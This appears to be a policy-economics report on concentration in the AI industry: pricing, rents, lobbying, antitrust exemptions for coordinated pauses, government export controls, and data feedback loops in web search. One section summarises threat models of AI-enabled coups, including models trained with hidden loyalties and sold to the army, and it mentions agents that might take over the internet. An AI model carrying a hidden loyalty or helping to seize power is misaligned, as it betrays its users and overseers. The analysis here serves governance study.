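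Two of her observations matter more for the model, because they suggest that AI companies in 2025 were not yet pricing as its monopolist would. First, the companies mostly charged per query because their costs arise that way, with little thought about what buyers would pay, whereas a monopolist pricing on the adoption frontier would base its fee on the wages that AI replaces. Second, entering the market had turned out to be much easier than people predicted two years earlier.

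### What a well-meaning seller would charge

A monopolist might choose not to charge as much as it could. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as their investors, and Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what prices such aims would imply. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) They begin with Lerner's rule, which gives the most profitable price P for a seller with marginal cost MC:

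(P − MC) / P = 1/ε

Here ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. For a seller with other aims, Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 in the formula with a number M. A seller that wants the greatest total benefit has an M of 0 and charges marginal cost. Concern about low-paid workers or sudden falls in wages raises M, which can exceed 1.

They then imagine an AI that could do the work of any one of 525 American occupations at half the cost of labour, and assume that 4 per cent of the affected workers move to other work each year. The table gives the seller's markup over its marginal cost.

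| What the seller cares about | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total benefit | 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | Above 32%, and highest for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| Profit, total benefit, inequality and stable wages | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid jobs | 20% |

A seller that wants only profit raises its markup over time because fewer people are left to compete with its AI. A seller that also wants stable wages charges more at first, to slow the change while people find other work, and then behaves like the profit-only seller once they have moved. A government with the same social aims as the seller in the last row, but no interest in profit for its own sake, would want a markup of at most 7 per cent at launch and none in the long run.

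If a job pays $30 an hour and AI can do it for $15, a monopolist interested only in profit charges about $20, and one that also values total benefit charges about $17. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, AI's work and a person's are interchangeable, so people still doing the job earn the same $20 or $17. The monopolist's high price protects their pay at the expense of customers. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that taxing AI would be a mistake while few companies sell it, because the price is already too high. The case for slowing adoption to protect workers would be stronger if many companies sold AI at close to cost.

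Inequality between households matters surprisingly little in their results. Cashiers are in the lowest-paid 5 per cent of occupations, but many live with someone who earns more, and their households are, on average, at the 42nd percentile of income. Keeping AI expensive to protect cashiers' pay therefore helps many households that are not poor.

Lehr and Restrepo disagree with Athey and Scott Morton mainly about whether a higher AI price brings work back. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, firms use less AI whenever its price rises, so wages recover. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms that have already adopted AI do not rehire until the price reaches the frontier. The first model is more plausible where firms can easily move tasks between people and software, and the second where they have closed a department. Lehr and Restrepo also assume that the profits go to investors within the economy,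 so none of the gain goes abroad.

### Rents and capital's share

AI could widen inequality even if a hundred companies sold it at cost, because it can shift income from the workers it replaces to the owners of whatever it needs, such as chips, electricity and land. Competition reduces the rents that come from having few sellers, but it does not stop this shift.

The model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* lets us measure the two effects separately. In its simplest version, complementary workers, such as engineers, both build AI and work in the rest of the economy. Firms use either AI or substitutable workers, such as clerks, whichever is cheaper. The table gives the results when AI is four times as productive as when firms first adopted it, with total output before AI set at 100.

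| | Before AI | Competing sellers | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' pay | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Engineers' pay | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| Monopoly profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total output | 100 | 125 | 119 |

When AI sellers compete in this example, they earn no monopoly profit, but clerks' pay still halves and engineers' pay doubles. Clerks cannot earn more than it costs to have AI do the same work, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. Engineers gain because AI companies compete with other firms to hire them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* notes that the same reasoning applies to computing equipment, energy, land and data. If AI needed mainly chips and power stations, their owners would receive much of what the engineers receive in this example, and income would move from labour to capital.

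Breaking up the monopolist would remove its profit of 12 and raise output by about 6, but it would also lower clerks' pay from 35 to 25. A competition authority cannot make firms hire clerks at the old wage when AI does the work for less. The breakup would, however, leave more output to share. With competing sellers, a tax on engineers could restore clerks' pay to 50 and leave the engineers 75. Under the monopolist, restoring clerks' pay the same way would leave the engineers 57, unless the government also taxed the profit.

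At this stage, a tax on the monopolist's profit alone could not fully compensate the clerks, because the profit is 12 and their loss is 15. In these simulations, the profit covers the loss only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms first adopted it. The model leaves out Schumpeter's argument that the hope of monopoly profit encourages research.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, similarly distinguishes the ordinary return on robots from the fees paid to a foreign owner of AI. In his simulations, a country that owns the AI can deal with inequality through progressive taxes and wealth taxes. A country that imports AI cannot tax the foreign owners' wealth, and taxes on company profits, robots or tokens mostly miss the fees. He finds that only a levy on AI revenue earned in the country, or on payments as they leave it, reaches the fees. The simulations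 show which taxes work but provide little evidence about the size of the problem, because he assumes that AI fees amount to about an eighth of output.

Competition policy would reduce those fees, but many countries that import AI have little influence over how many companies sell it. Some economists would tax the rent instead. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on large firms' AI profits above the level they earned before adopting AI, to fund a tax credit for workers in exposed jobs. The surcharge would not apply to ordinary investment. But rent is hard to identify in a business with large upfront costs. A developer that spent $1 billion on training before it sold anything would start from a profit of zero or less, and a poorly designed surcharge would tax the recovery of that $1 billion as rent.

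## The political objection: control over an input everyone uses

Even if developers sold AI at cost and governments shared out the gains, some critics would still object to the small number of developers. A low price does not determine who sets the terms of use, who influences regulations, which research gets done or what happens when a supplier fails.

### Private rules

Electricity companies usually have to serve anyone in their area who pays, but AI developers can turn customers away and decide what the others may do with their models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a maker of programming tools that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access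 to Windsurf* (2025). Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself for breaking its terms, as Wired reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025).

Such a refusal does little harm if another developer sells something as good, but more if all the leading developers have the same rule. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, so a start-up cannot avoid that restriction by switching among them.

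Some of the rules AI developers set protect the public, such as a refusal to help anyone make a biological weapon, and a legislature would probably ban much the same uses. But a developer can change its terms overnight, while a legislature would have to debate a ban in public, courts could review it, and voters could remove the people who passed it.

### Lobbying and capture

An industry with few firms is also easier to organise politically. Suppose a safety rule would cost AI developers $3 billion and be worth $10 to each of 330 million Americans. The total benefit of $3.3 billion exceeds the cost, but hardly anyone will campaign over $10. If three developers share the cost, each has $1 billion at stake and will hire lobbyists whatever the others do. If 300 share it, each has $10 million at stake and many will leave the lobbying to others. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument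 in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Economists call it regulatory capture when regulators end up serving the industry they oversee.

AI companies are spending more on lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The older technology companies spend more, but their budgets have grown less. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million, both close to their usual level, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

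Large technology companies spend little on lobbying compared with what they invest. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million of lobbying by eleven technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter. The five largest American technology companies invested nearly 8,000 times as much that quarter.

AI developers, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, argues that such sums drown out everyone else.

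The industry was divided, however. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in one primary election in the state. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

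The AI super PACs' spending produced few visible victories. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that they spent $79 million across 68 seats and that most of the Republicans they backed lost. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But election results may understate the spending's effect, because a candidate who saw more than $8 million spent against Bores might quietly drop a bill. By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and much of their other general-election money went to safe seats. Spending on a safe seat cannot change the result, but it may make the winner more willing to listen to the company afterwards.

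Firms can also gain from regulation itself. A testing requirement that cost every developer $20 million a year would take about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, and 20 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. Amodei thinks whether firms gain depends on what the regulation contains, and Fortune (2026) reported his claim that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow the frontier companies down. One example that supports him is SB 53, the Californian law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Anthropic backed the law and proposed an early version of its exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million. Such an exemption removes most of the burden on newcomers, so it is worth looking for in any rule that a large developer supports.

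### Research that only a few can do

Whoever owns the compute decides which expensive experiments to run. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. By then the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. About 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

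The gap in hardware is even wider. Princeton, one of the better-equipped universities, announced a cluster of 300 H100 chips in 2024. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 5,800 times as much compute as that cluster.

Companies have paid for research that no university could afford and have published a good deal of it, but they choose questions that suit their business. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, found that private companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities and favoured methods that need a lot of data and computing. A hospital that wanted a small model that could run on an old computer might find few people working on one.

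Many academic questions do not require a frontier model, and researchers can study open-weight models instead. The gap matters most when outsiders want to check what a developer says about its best model, because they need the developer's permission. More computing power would let universities run bigger experiments but would not give them access to the weights of Claude or GPT.

### Failing together

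Suppose twenty banks use AI to approve payments, and each bank's supplier is down one day in a hundred. If the suppliers are separate and fail independently, one bank has an outage every five days on average, and its customers can usually pay some other way. If all twenty use the same supplier, the average number of outages is the same, but they hit every bank on the same day, and none of their customers can pay.

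A large supplier may well be more reliable than the alternatives. If it fails one day in a thousand and they fail one day in a hundred, each bank has a tenth as many failures, but all the banks stop together about once in three years. Each bank has good reason to choose the large supplier. But no bank takes into account that its choice makes a general stoppage more likely, so the banks together may depend on one supplier more than is good for the public.

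A fault at one cloud provider can already disrupt many services at once. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia interrupted Snapchat, Signal, Lloyds Bank and many others. Amazon traced it to two automated programs that updated the same address record and left it blank.

AI adds a subtler danger, because a model can give thousands of firms the same wrong answer while it keeps running. Using models from several developers reduces this risk less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got an answer wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

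### From market power to political power

Korinek and Vipra end their study of the AI market by warning that if AI comes to do much of the work that now takes human intelligence, a few companies' control of it could give them political power.

Rulers have always needed other people. A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep the state running, and coups often fail because these people refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. A leader could order that the government's AI systems be made loyal to him personally. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model and then sell it to the army. Or a small group could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

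Concentration increases the danger from AI models with hidden loyalties and from one group having sole use of the most advanced AI. A secretly disloyal model could do far more damage if most government offices used it than if 2 per cent did. A group could have sole use only if it were far ahead of all its rivals, which might happen if AI began to improve itself quickly. Several developers of similar strength could detect and resist one another's schemes.

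*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way for citizens to lose political influence, one that involves no plot. Governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service. If wages shrink and most tax revenue comes from a few AI companies, governments will have more reason to listen to those companies.

No one has yet tried to seize power with AI, so the case rests on reasoning and history. People in the industry make it too. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) lists AI companies among those who might seize power, since they control data centres and models and are in daily contact with millions of people. But a company needs electricity, chips and courts that protect its property, and a government can take all of these away. A takeover by a head of state with the help of a willing or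 frightened developer therefore seems more likely than one by a chief executive alone.

### The safety case for a few developers

Others think AI is safer with few developers. An inspector can get to know three companies far better than thirty, and one company's good practice can spread quickly. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access that Anthropic's employees have. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman soon promised access at OpenAI too.

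Large developers can also afford better security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its owner's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that keeping them from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. This security is largely a fixed cost, so each of twenty developers would have to pay for it separately. More developers would also give thieves more targets. If each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 14 per cent with three developers and 64 per cent with twenty.

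The smaller developers would probably hold less dangerous models, so those percentages overstate the difference. Security at a few companies also doesn't reduce the risks from open-weight models. The argument is strongest if the best closed models are well ahead of the best open ones.

The third advantage is that a few companies could agree to slow down. Three developers monitoring one another have three pairs to check, while twenty have 190. But small numbers alone have not produced restraint. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Each developer would like the others to stop, but falls behind if it stops alone.

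### The request for an antitrust exemption

Developers could escape this trap by agreeing to stop together, but American antitrust law may forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering the reasons, and a pause looks much like a limit on output.

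Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on that model and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone fixes the problem. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. If the developers sign a contract with each other, a court might condemn it outright. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test still halts another's work. The written promises, inspections and penalties that would enforce a pause are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

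Safety may not work as a defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because it thought price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A developer that loses can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown and for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors arrange it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, as did Elon Musk, who rents data centres to Anthropic. In July, OpenAI researchers had signed a petition asking for much the same, called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race (Axios,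 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

The reaction was mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) quotes him as saying that they were asking for barriers to entry. Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already made an illegal agreement to slow down, at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Felstead had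 predicted this kind of litigation. When the companies asked Congress and the regulators for a broad exemption, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

It is reasonable to be suspicious when AI developers ask for an exemption to slow down together, even if every executive is sincere, because a slowdown would be very profitable. In Amodei's example, a developer with $4 billion in revenue loses money only because it is already training its next model. If all developers postponed their next models by a year, this developer would make $3 billion after running costs. A developer that cared only about profit would ask for the same exemption as one that cared only about safety, so an official could not tell from the request which motive was behind it.

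The design of any permission to coordinate matters more than the motive behind it. A pause triggered by failed safety tests does not require competitors to discuss prices or customers, and it should end when the tests are passed or a fixed date arrives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They would instead set up a structure for safety talks that lasts until Washington has what they regard as real leadership. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

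The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, consulted antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them also rejected an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a letter saying whether the department would challenge it. The letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, or settle the law in Europe. One specialist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

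Felstead's cleanest answer is a law that makes every developer stop at a defined danger point. Developers would not be conspiring by obeying it, and it would also bind those that refused to sign an agreement. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. If Amodei's timetable is right, a narrow letter from the Justice Department is probably the only one of these measures that could arrive in time.

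### The government's lever

A government can also command a few developers more easily than many. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology that may leave the country, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July in what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a "fragile truce". OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) points out that the president's executive order on AI that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

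The Pentagon used a different power when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

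Such powers protect the public when officials use them against a danger in the product, under a published rule that covers every developer and can be reviewed by a court. The June withdrawal showed that a government can stop a model within days, as anyone worried about a dangerous release would want. But customers lost the models for nearly three weeks, and The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in November the administration was still withholding details of its testing framework. Without a published test, nobody outside the government can tell whether it is blocking models because they are dangerous or because their developers disobeyed it.

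Both sides have a fair argument in the Pentagon's case. Voters elect a government, not Anthropic, to decide how the army fights, and an army has good reason to avoid depending on software that its supplier can alter. But a ministry with those worries could buy from someone else. The designation went further by marking Anthropic as a risk after it had asked for limits on surveillance that would have protected the public from the government. The few other developers can see this, and each may decide not to ask for such limits. If the Pentagon had twenty suppliers, a few would probably still refuse its terms, but it could also do without them more easily.

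## Whether data and habit protect the leading firm

Having only a few developers does less lasting harm if newcomers can overtake them. Data and habit might prevent that. A data feedback loop may let the leader keep improving faster than anyone else, and people tend to stay with the product they have, even when a better one is easy to get.

### How the loop works

Suppose millions of people ask a chatbot to draft letters. Some send the draft unchanged, some rewrite it, and some give up. The developer uses these reactions to train the next version. If the letters improve, more people choose the chatbot, and their reactions provide more data.

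The feedback loop gives a firm a lasting lead only if every step works. The developer has to learn something from users' reactions that it could not learn more cheaply elsewhere. People then have to notice the resulting improvement and be willing to switch.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the strength of these steps. Let R be the number of users the leader has for each user of its rival, and let A be what that ratio would be if both had the same data. Suppose that whenever the leader's relative use rises by 1 per cent, its better product raises its relative number of users by a further g per cent. The market then settles where

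R = A × R^g, which gives R = A^(1/(1 − g)).

If A is 1.5, the leader would have 60 per cent of users without the loop. The loop raises that share to 69 per cent if g is 0.5, and to 98 per cent if g is 0.9. If g is above 1, two equally good products cannot share the market for long, and the market tips towards whichever gets ahead.

ICLE, a law-and-economics centre, said in 2024 that there was little evidence for such effects. It also objected that if improving a product with data counts as a barrier to entry, then so does competition itself. That is a fair point about any single improvement, but the worry about the loop is that an equally able rival could not make the same improvement because it lacks the users.

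### When the loop helps the laggard

The loop can also work for a company that is behind, because a start-up collects fresh data too once its product is in use. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a light-hearted summary of Gans's research that he had Claude write, compares the start-up to a poor student whose study group helps her catch up with classmates who own more textbooks.

Whether a rival catches up with the leading firm depends on how quickly the value of extra data falls. Suppose the leader has 10,000 rated conversations, its rival has 1,000, and each collects 1,000 more. This doubles the rival's data and increases the leader's by a tenth. If each doubling brings the same improvement, which economists call logarithmic returns, the rival gains about seven times as much as the leader.

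The leading firm has more users, so it will probably collect more data. If it has ten times as many conversations as its rival and keeps collecting ten times as many, both firms double their data at the same time. The gap in quality then stays the same if each doubling improves quality equally, and narrows only if each doubling adds less than the one before. For example, suppose a product's error rate is 1 divided by the square root of the number of conversations. If the leader starts at 1 per cent, the rival starts at 3.2 per cent. When both have a hundred times more data, the rates are 0.1 and 0.32 per cent. The leader still has ten times the data, but few users could notice the difference in errors.

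A start-up first has to get people to use its product, and Gans warns in his summary that an inferior product can survive if it is built into a popular platform. In his survey, *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he puts most weight on whether firms can trade data. A company that can buy the data it lacks does not need to wait for users to supply it.

Competition can also make a small lead grow. To learn, a company has to try new things on its users, some of which will turn out worse. *Competing Bandits* (2020) models rivals with this problem. A company that experiments gives slightly poorer service for a while, loses users, and then has fewer people to learn from. A small advantage in data can therefore grow until one company has most of the market. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulated a company that had the market to itself before a rival arrived,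 then removed either the company's early data or the reputation it had built up. In both cases, the remaining advantage still gave the company a substantial boost.

### Paying people to try Bing

Web search is the best test of these ideas because it has had a dominant firm and a data loop for two decades. Google has about 90 per cent of the world market and spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. It says people prefer it and that competition is "only a click away".

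Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, using Americans from a paid survey panel in spring 2024. In the study, 2,354 desktop users installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The researchers analysed the 1,461 who searched often enough, had a consistent search engine and kept the extension for two months. Of these, 96 per cent used Google. The table shows what the researchers offered the Google users and the share of their searches on Bing at the end.

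| Group | Offer to Google users | People analysed | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Advice about bookmarks | 52 | About 1% |
| Active Choice | Help with setting whichever default they preferred | 149 | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 1,059 | 22% |
| Default Change | $10 to use Bing for two days, then no reminder | 136 | 40% |

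The Active Choice result supports Google's case. When people had to choose a search engine and the survey showed them how to change the setting, 1.2 per cent of Google users moved to Bing, while 14 per cent of Bing users moved to Google.

In the Switch Bonus group, 58 per cent of Google users switched to Bing for two weeks in return for $10. When asked to choose again without payment, 33 per cent of the switchers kept Bing, and two-thirds of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. Bing users who tried Google did not change their minds in this way, which suggests that they already knew how good Google was.

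Many people cared very little which search engine they used, as a payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 per cent during the two weeks. Even $25 raised it only to 74 per cent, because some people cared a great deal.

The Default Change group shows the effect of habit most clearly. Two months after being paid for two days to switch to Bing, the group still made 40 per cent of its searches there. Of those who kept Bing, 38 per cent said they preferred it, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34 per cent of users never reconsider their search engine, although changing the setting costs less than a cent. On this evidence, being the default helps a firm mainly because people never find out what the alternative is like.

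The extension also reversed the order of Bing's results for half of those offered $10, so that the last result on each page came first. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, and people rated Bing's results lower. The reversed results were about as bad as Google users had initially expected Bing's to be. Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant, though the true drop could be as high as 9 points.

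### What Bing would gain from Google's data

Allcott and colleagues then measured how much a search engine improves with data from its users. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and recorded how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. They compared each term with itself over time, rather than common terms with rare ones, because common searches such as "facebook.com" can be easy to satisfy anyway. They counted only the improvement that came from changes in Bing's top result.

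The returns to search data were close to logarithmic, with each doubling of searches for a term raising the click-through rate by about half a percentage point, whether the term had a hundred earlier searches or a thousand. With access to Google's data, Bing's overall rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

Combining this with the experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimated what different changes would do to the American desktop market.

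| Change | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| No inattention, switching costs or misperceptions | 75.8% | $5.92 |
| Choice screen on Google's Chrome browser | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing as the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data | 88.9% | $0.01 |

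Removing all the frictions raises Bing's share from 11 to 24 per cent, so habit and ignorance explain part of Google's dominance. But most people would still choose Google. Almost all the gain to users goes to people on Microsoft's Edge browser, many of whom are stuck with Bing and would rather have Google, so habit can also protect a weaker firm.

Data sharing does almost nothing because the improvement is small, few people respond to small improvements, and most people would never hear of it. The data loop adds only about 1 per cent to the effect of any other change on market shares. That corresponds to a g of about 0.01 in the formula above, far from the value at which a market tips.

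The estimates cover only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on a phone. The volunteers were younger, richer and better educated than most Americans, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually ready to switch for $10. Allcott and colleagues describe their data-sharing results as speculative. The calculation relies on new search terms, which may not behave like old ones, and leaves out Google's possible response. If users react to quality as strongly as the data allow, data sharing becomes more effective, but still much less effective than removing habit and ignorance.

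The researchers also disclosed ties to both companies. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff had worked at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow had consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network funded by Microsoft. Bing supplied the search logs. The researchers registered their plan for the experiment before collecting data, which limits how much these ties could have influenced the results.

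### Small search engines and rare searches

A newcomer has much less data than Bing, which is already big, and Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, found that additional data matter more to a search engine that has little. They worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, in April 2020. Cliqz took 5,000 German users' searches, ranging from very common to very rare, and produced results for each using between 0.1 and 100 per cent of its data, without changing its algorithm. Several hundred people then rated a sample of the results without knowing which came from Cliqz, Google or Bing.

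For common searches, Cliqz did as well as Google, and its results stopped improving once it used about a fifth of its data. For rare searches, which made up 74 per cent of the traffic, it did much worse, and its results were still improving when it used all of its data. Klein and colleagues concluded that making large search engines share data is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient.

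The 74 per cent figure partly reflects the size of the sample. A search that occurs once a week among Cliqz's users may occur thousands of times among Google's. In Bing's data, terms with fewer than 100 searches in a year made up about 39 per cent of searches. The experiment also could not show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data, since Google also has a larger index of web pages.

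The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. On Allcott and colleagues' curve, a search engine with a thousandth of Google's searches for a given term would be ten doublings behind, or about five percentage points in clicks, a real handicap compared with Bing's small one of 1.3 points. Klein and colleagues measured the quality of results but not whether better results would bring in users, the part of the loop that Allcott and colleagues found weakest. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

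Investors may avoid small firms with little data, even those with good ideas. In a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller, if such a firm invests heavily and brings out a better product, the dominant firm can copy it more cheaply because its data lower the cost of each improvement. Few people therefore fund the small firm, and the dominant firm can invest less too.

### What happens when a company loses the leader's help

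A Chinese experiment shows how fast a follower can learn by itself. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studies a technology company whose mobile app suggests searches as people type. The company combined its own suggestions with suggestions from the leading search engine. For 108 days, it withheld the leader's suggestions from some of 2.3 million users, chosen at random.

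These users clicked on suggestions 4.6 per cent less often than the others. Based on the link Lei and colleagues estimated between clicks on suggestions and clicks on the top search result, a fall of that size would lower the latter by a little under 1 per cent. Heavy users were affected more than light users.

Clicks fell by 8 to 9 per cent in the first three weeks but by only about 4 per cent in the last three or four. The company's own suggestions improved as people used them, and the effect was smaller for searches on which it had gathered more data. Lei and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but they ruled out several other explanations, such as users getting used to the change.

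This fits the case in which the loop helps a laggard. It also means that a follower that relies on a leader's suggestions improves its own more slowly, because they get less use. Companies that build products on another developer's AI model may face the same trade-off. The experiment does not show what raw data alone would be worth, because it withheld finished suggestions, which combine the leader's data with its algorithms.

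### How far AI resembles search

*Contested Ground* (2025) attributes the strength of earlier internet platforms to network effects, data feedback loops and free services. AI chatbots have these features to varying degrees. Direct network effects are weak, since a chatbot's answers are no worse if none of your friends use it. Free chatbots are common, but each answer costs far more to produce than a page of search results, so it is harder for firms to keep chatbots free indefinitely.

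The data loop is harder to assess. According to the OECD, developers go only a few months before rivals offer models that beat theirs on both price and quality. If the loop were strong, the first company to attract hundreds of millions of users should have pulled away from the rest. The OECD's finding is good evidence against a strong loop so far, but it concerns model performance, not who uses the models. Korinek and Vipra still name tipping as a concern.

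Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that data do not currently keep newcomers out of generative AI, because developers can download or buy training data. That is plausible for text, pictures and other pre-training material, but it applies less to records of how people use a product, which developers have little reason to sell to competitors. By Gans's test, an advantage in those records should last longer. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, makes a similar point from the critics' side, using Google's search monopoly as her case. She argues that market power comes less from the size of a company's existing data than from its control over how new data are produced and who can use them.

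How useful such records are depends on the task. A developer that wants to improve a model's programming can write thousands of problems and run the answers to see whether they work, so it doesn't need feedback from users. It is much harder to check by machine whether a condolence letter struck the right tone, so a record of what people kept and rewrote is useful. Records from agents, which carry out whole tasks such as booking a trip, may be more useful than chat logs, since they show each step and whether the task succeeded.

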